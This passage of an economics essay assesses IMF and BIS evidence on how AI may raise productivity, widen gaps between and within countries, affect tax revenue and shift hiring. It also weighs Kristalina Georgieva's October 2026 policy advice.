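Still, neither account from July attributes the American gains to AI, and output per worker can rise in a boom for other reasons. Firms often work their existing staff and equipment harder before they hire. New servers raise capital per worker, and a larger share of output may come from industries such as chipmaking, where each worker produces a lot. Bontadini and colleagues also studied 2017 to 2024, mostly before chatbots were widely used. The first-quarter figures fit a demand shock better, since the countries that beat their forecasts by the most were those selling AI hardware.

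More convincing evidence would come from industries that use AI without building or selling it. If insurers, law firms and retailers that adopted AI early raised their TFP more than similar firms that adopted it late, and the gap opened only after adoption, hardware spending could not easily explain the difference. Growth in AI companies' sales would be weaker evidence, because customers, like the insurer with unchanged claims, can pay for a service that doesn't raise their output.

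Britain is a useful test at the national level because many of its jobs are exposed to AI and it is not among the main hardware exporters. IMF staff raised their forecast for British growth in 2026 from 0.8 percent in April to 1.3 percent in October. That is still slightly below the 1.4 percent of 2025, and AI is only one possible reason for the upgrade.

Gourinchas's judgement therefore still looks right for the world, though it is less secure for the United States. A levelling-off in data-centre spending would help settle the American case. If TFP then kept rising quickly for several years, the construction boom could no longer explain the growth.

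## Who gains, and what policy can change

Even if AI raises world growth by half a percentage point a year, most of the extra income could go to countries and people who are already rich. Georgieva warned in October 2025 that AI, though it may lift productivity, is also "a source of divergence within countries and across countries" (IMF, *Managing Director GPA Press Briefing*, 2025).

Georgieva was presenting the AI Preparedness Index, which IMF staff use to score 174 countries between 0 and 1 on their readiness to adopt AI. The score is the sum of four parts: digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.64, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34.

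### The gap between countries

Cerutti and colleagues combined this index with two other measures in April 2025 to estimate what each region would gain. One is exposure, which they define as the share of workers in occupations with above-median exposure to AI. The other is access to the chips, data and computing that AI needs. For each region:

TFP gain = TFP gain in a benchmark country × (region's preparedness × region's exposure) ÷ (benchmark's preparedness × benchmark's exposure) × access

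Access equals 1 for a region that can obtain the technology freely. The benchmark comes from the IMF's British model and implies that total factor productivity in the United States would rise over ten years by 1.5 percent in a low case and 4.3 percent in a high case.

Because the terms multiply, a country's weaknesses compound. In services sold mostly at home, such as education, health care and retail, low-income countries have about 70 percent of American exposure and 45 percent of American preparedness, for example, so their TFP gain is 32 percent of the American one.

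Cerutti and colleagues entered these gains into an IMF model of world trade and investment. After ten years, world GDP is 1.3 percent higher in the low case and nearly 4 percent higher in the high case.

| Region | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| China | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1 | 3.2 |
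| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 0.7 | 2.2 |

*Percent rise in GDP after ten years, with free access to AI.*

Cerutti and colleagues write that the growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Their regional results support this mainly for the "rest of the world" group. The advanced regions gain 2 to 2.5 times as much as that group, and 1.6 to 2 times as much as the group labelled low-income.

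Every region is still richer with AI than without it. In the high case, low-income countries end the decade about 2.6 percent further behind the United States than they would without AI, a loss of a quarter of a percentage point of catch-up growth each year. They have little catch-up growth to lose, because even before counting AI, Li and colleagues projected that poorer countries would stop closing the gap in the medium term. They found that these countries had been catching up before the pandemic.

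Trade restrictions would widen the gap. If limited access halved the TFP gain in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China, their GDP gain in the high case would fall by about one percentage point on average. The United States would then gain more than three times as much as low-income countries.

Poorer countries might even grow more slowly at first. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses a model in which advanced economies adopt AI early while the cost of capital rises. Businesses in emerging economies therefore pay more to borrow before AI has made them more productive. The divergence is temporary but could last a long time.

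Growth figures from 2023 allow a first test of these models. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compared 16 industries in 56 economies. They found that industries with high exposure, such as finance and education, outgrew those with low exposure, such as farming and construction, by more in better-prepared countries. Where preparedness was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between countries, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry and a little-exposed one was two percentage points larger.

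They then applied the same rise in preparedness to every country's mix of industries. Compared with Cambodia, where the effect was smallest, growth rose by 0.6 points more in the average advanced economy and 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy. The gap between the two groups is only 0.2 points, and it reflects what the countries produce. The 0.6 and 0.4 figures are relative to Cambodia, so they do not show how much AI adds to growth in either group.

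The result points in the same direction as that of Cerutti and colleagues, but only weakly confirms it. Both teams use the IMF index, and few firms had reorganised their work by 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Well-prepared countries also have good schools, networks and courts, which could have helped finance and information services grow faster without AI. Gambacorta and colleagues controlled for industrial robots but did not report the same test for earlier years, which would have helped rule this out.

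### Pay, profits and taxes

Gains also differ widely within one country. In the IMF's model of Britain, Li and colleagues report that incomes rise by 2 percent for low-income workers and by almost 14 percent for high-income workers. At those rates, someone earning £20,000 would gain £400 a year, and someone earning £100,000 would gain almost £14,000. Everyone in the model keeps a job, so these figures exclude people who become unemployed, who are likely to lose most.

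Part of the gap comes from ownership. On 12 October 2026 Georgieva warned that AI could shift the economy from labour towards capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Che and colleagues find that such a shift favours older households, which own more assets, over younger ones that live mainly on wages.

It also matters for public finances. Georgieva wrote three days later that even if AI speeds up growth, it could lower workers' incomes, widen inequality and "erode the tax base". Many governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so revenue can grow more slowly than the economy when income shifts from wages to profits. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and labour's share of output falls from 60 to 55 percent, close to the fall Rockall and colleagues assumed for Britain.

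| | Before AI | Output up 10 percent | Output up 1.3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 101.3 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| Capital income | 40 | 49.5 | 45.6 |
| Tax revenue | 29 | 31.1 | 28.6 |

Revenue rises if output grows a lot, although workers as a group are less than 1 percent better off. Revenue and labour income both fall if output grows only as much as Cerutti and colleagues project for the world in their low case. Output has to rise by about 2.7 percent for revenue to break even. Georgieva's warning about the tax base is therefore most serious if AI replaces many workers but adds little to growth.

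### The argument behind her advice

Georgieva's October article sets out three principles for policymakers: preserve stability, enable adoption and support workers. She argues from four premises that policy can make AI both productive and widely beneficial, and each premise supports part of her advice.

1. AI raises productivity only where firms adopt it. Governments should make it easier for firms to start and close, through simpler taxes, better insolvency law and less red tape, and should help startups find risk capital.
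2. Governments can make their countries readier for AI. They should build digital networks and power supplies and teach the skills people need to use AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, targeted subsidies and guarantees could attract private money.
3. Training, safety nets and taxes can spread the gains without blocking adoption. Governments should keep unemployment insurance, expand retraining, leave firms free to recruit, and avoid taxes that excessively favour or impede automation.
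4. The gains depend on a stable economy. Regulators should contain financial risks and test banks' cyber defences, central banks should keep prices stable, and finance ministries should re-examine their medium-term budgets.

The adoption premise is the easiest to accept, since unused software produces nothing. Some evidence from Asia also supports it. About 6 percent of firms there ask for AI skills in their job advertisements, and webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia* (2026) reports that demand for workers has grown faster at firms that adopt AI, even in occupations highly exposed to it. But successful firms may have more money to try AI, so adoption may not have caused their growth.

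### How much preparation can do

Cerutti and colleagues tested the second premise by raising each group's preparedness to the level of its best-prepared country. In their test, emerging Asia rose from 0.50 to Malaysia's 0.63, other emerging markets from 0.50 to Chile's 0.59, and low-income countries from 0.38 to 0.48. They found that these increases would narrow the gap with advanced economies but were unlikely to close it.

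Low-income countries would be about 26 percent better prepared, so under the formula their TFP gain would be 26 percent larger. If GDP rose in proportion, it would grow by 3.4 percent in the high case instead of 2.7, still well short of the European Union's 4.4. Even if they were as prepared as the United States, their TFP gain in services sold domestically would be only 70 percent of the American gain, because fewer of their workers do jobs that AI can affect.

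Georgieva can reply that her advice holds even if the gap does not close, because a country that gains 3.4 percent is better off than one that gains 2.7. Many of the reforms would be worthwhile even without AI. Better insolvency law and easier access to finance help capital and workers move to stronger firms, and Li and colleagues expected such changes to add more to growth than AI would.

Poor countries may not have to follow the same path as rich ones. Cerutti and colleagues point to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system that reached people bank branches had never served, and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals used. Cheap, open models make AI easier to access, but people still need electricity and a connection to digital networks, both of which Georgieva called for in Bangkok.

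Gambacorta and colleagues at the BIS tested the four parts of the index separately and found effects of similar size, so their results are less help to Georgieva in choosing which to improve first. Cerutti and colleagues recommend that countries with weak foundations begin with infrastructure and skills, which seems sensible because firms cannot use AI without them.

### Are jobs shifting or disappearing?

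Georgieva's remarks in Bangkok sound contradictory. *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026) reports that on 12 October she called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" and said it was already reshaping the labour market. She said workers with AI skills were earning more, but this had not led to broad job growth, while lower-paid work in restaurants and on building sites was expanding. But in her article of 15 October she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. The same article cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employer demand "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations".

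That research covers about 40 million online job advertisements in 19 economies. Jason Lee (2026) reports on the Korean site Prism Agenda that IMF staff compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI in the same country, industry and month. Demand for the two groups moved together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the more-exposed group fell behind in 2024 and 2025. The decline of nearly 10 percent is relative to the less-exposed group, a comparison Georgieva's phrase leaves out.

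Job advertisements for exposed occupations can decline relative to others while the total stays the same. If employers advertise 100 jobs, split evenly between exposed and less-exposed occupations, and the split later shifts to about 47 and 53, the exposed group has fallen by roughly 10 percent relative to the other. Advertisements also reflect only new hiring. If an occupation normally replaces a tenth of its staff each year, 10 percent fewer vacancies would shrink it by 1 percent in a year.

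Georgieva's statements are therefore consistent if "the job market" means total employment. But "no apparent impact" is too strong a description of hiring. Her remark on 12 October that AI is "shifting demand for people" describes the evidence better, and she added that this might not remain true.

Comparing within industries removes much of the effect of a general slowdown, but high interest rates in 2024 and 2025 may still have reduced office hiring more than other hiring in the same firms. Online job advertisements also miss informal work, which is common in poorer countries.

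One finding supports Georgieva's view that demand is moving. Lee reports that the decline appeared when AI could complete tasks of about an hour and did not deepen as AI became able to do a day's work. Employers began asking for people who could build AI agents or connect AI to company documents. But only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, and IMF staff found no visible movement towards jobs less exposed to AI. The staff also considered a scenario in which the effects on employment all arrive in the next recession.

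Young people are the most vulnerable because they depend on new job openings. Georgieva said they were the people to worry about "first and foremost", because many careers begin in routine jobs. In Singapore, 74.4 percent of university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4 percent a year earlier, according to Fore. Lee cites a Bank of Korea estimate that South Koreans aged 15 to 29 lost 211,000 jobs between July 2022 and July 2025, almost all in industries highly exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 209,000. South Korea's young population is also shrinking, and Korean experts disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

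Countries with growing populations face a different version of this problem. India, Indonesia and the Philippines have many workers in farming and other jobs that AI affects little, but Lee reports that the jobs they need to create are more exposed to AI. In Cerutti and colleagues' formula, higher exposure only means a larger productivity gain. Their model does not include unemployment, so it leaves out the risk that AI could make it harder for graduates to find a first office job.

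On 16 October Georgieva gave her most optimistic summary, saying in a panel discussion that "the net impact is positive" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). She said that about 10 percent of jobs might change or be new, that repetitive work would go, and that people who profited from the investment boom would spend money on services and create jobs there. She added that "services don't pay a lot" and that young people who would once have entered routine professional work were serving coffee instead.

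The number of jobs is a poor measure of such a change. If someone who would have earned $50,000 as a junior analyst earns $30,000 in a café instead, employment stays the same, but their income is 40 percent lower and the government collects less tax. The café job also depends on customers whose income comes from the boom, so it may disappear if investment falls.

### Sharing the gains without slowing them

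On the same panel, Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI with freer trade, which brought an overall benefit while many millions of people lost their livelihoods. He said governments have to help the losers, or "you get a backlash". The comparison supports Georgieva's call for safety nets and shows that a larger economy does not automatically compensate the people who lose out.

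Retraining is an uncertain remedy when so few workers change occupation and employers want fewer beginners. A course can teach someone to use AI, but not the judgement people acquire in a first job. Georgieva proposes starting early and rethinking education so that people keep learning throughout their careers instead of relying on one set of skills. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who spoke with her on 12 October, suggested borrowing from the measures governments took after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic.

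Her advice on taxes is stronger. If a worker costs a firm $40,000 in pay and $8,000 in payroll tax, and an AI service can do the same work for $45,000, the firm saves $3,000 by switching. Without the tax, the worker would be $5,000 cheaper. A more balanced system would remove that incentive but still let the firm adopt a service costing $30,000, while a special $20,000 tax on automation would make both services cost more than the worker.

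Striking a balance becomes harder if capital's share of income keeps rising. Governments would then need more revenue from capital, but most of the output gain in the British model comes from new investment, which higher taxes could discourage. Governments could let firms deduct the full cost of an investment and tax the profits that remain. This would spare barely profitable projects while collecting more from very profitable ones. Che and colleagues still find that redistribution reduces efficiency to some extent, depending on a country's public finances and the age of its population.

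Debt is the most immediate limit. Networks, power lines and training cost money now, while extra tax revenue may take years to arrive. Georgieva acknowledges that "with debt already high, policymakers will need to make hard choices." Much of her programme is cheap. Insolvency reform and legal certainty need little spending, and ending tax breaks that favour automation would raise money. However, the cheap measures mostly promote adoption, while unemployment insurance and retraining are expensive. A government short of money could adopt only the cheap measures and speed up AI without doing much for the people it displaces.

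Safeguards may also conflict with speed. On 16 October Georgieva said that AI's risks might exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards and an ethical framework, and she favoured a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). She compared AI development to a Formula 1 race that needs barriers to protect the public. Such barriers do not slow the cars, but some of her financial advice would slow AI development, because tighter capital and concentration requirements limit what banks can lend to AI companies. She argues that a crash would be worse than this slowdown. The pullback IMF staff modelled in October would take 1.1 percent off world GDP by 2028, almost as much as AI adds in ten years in Cerutti and colleagues' low case.
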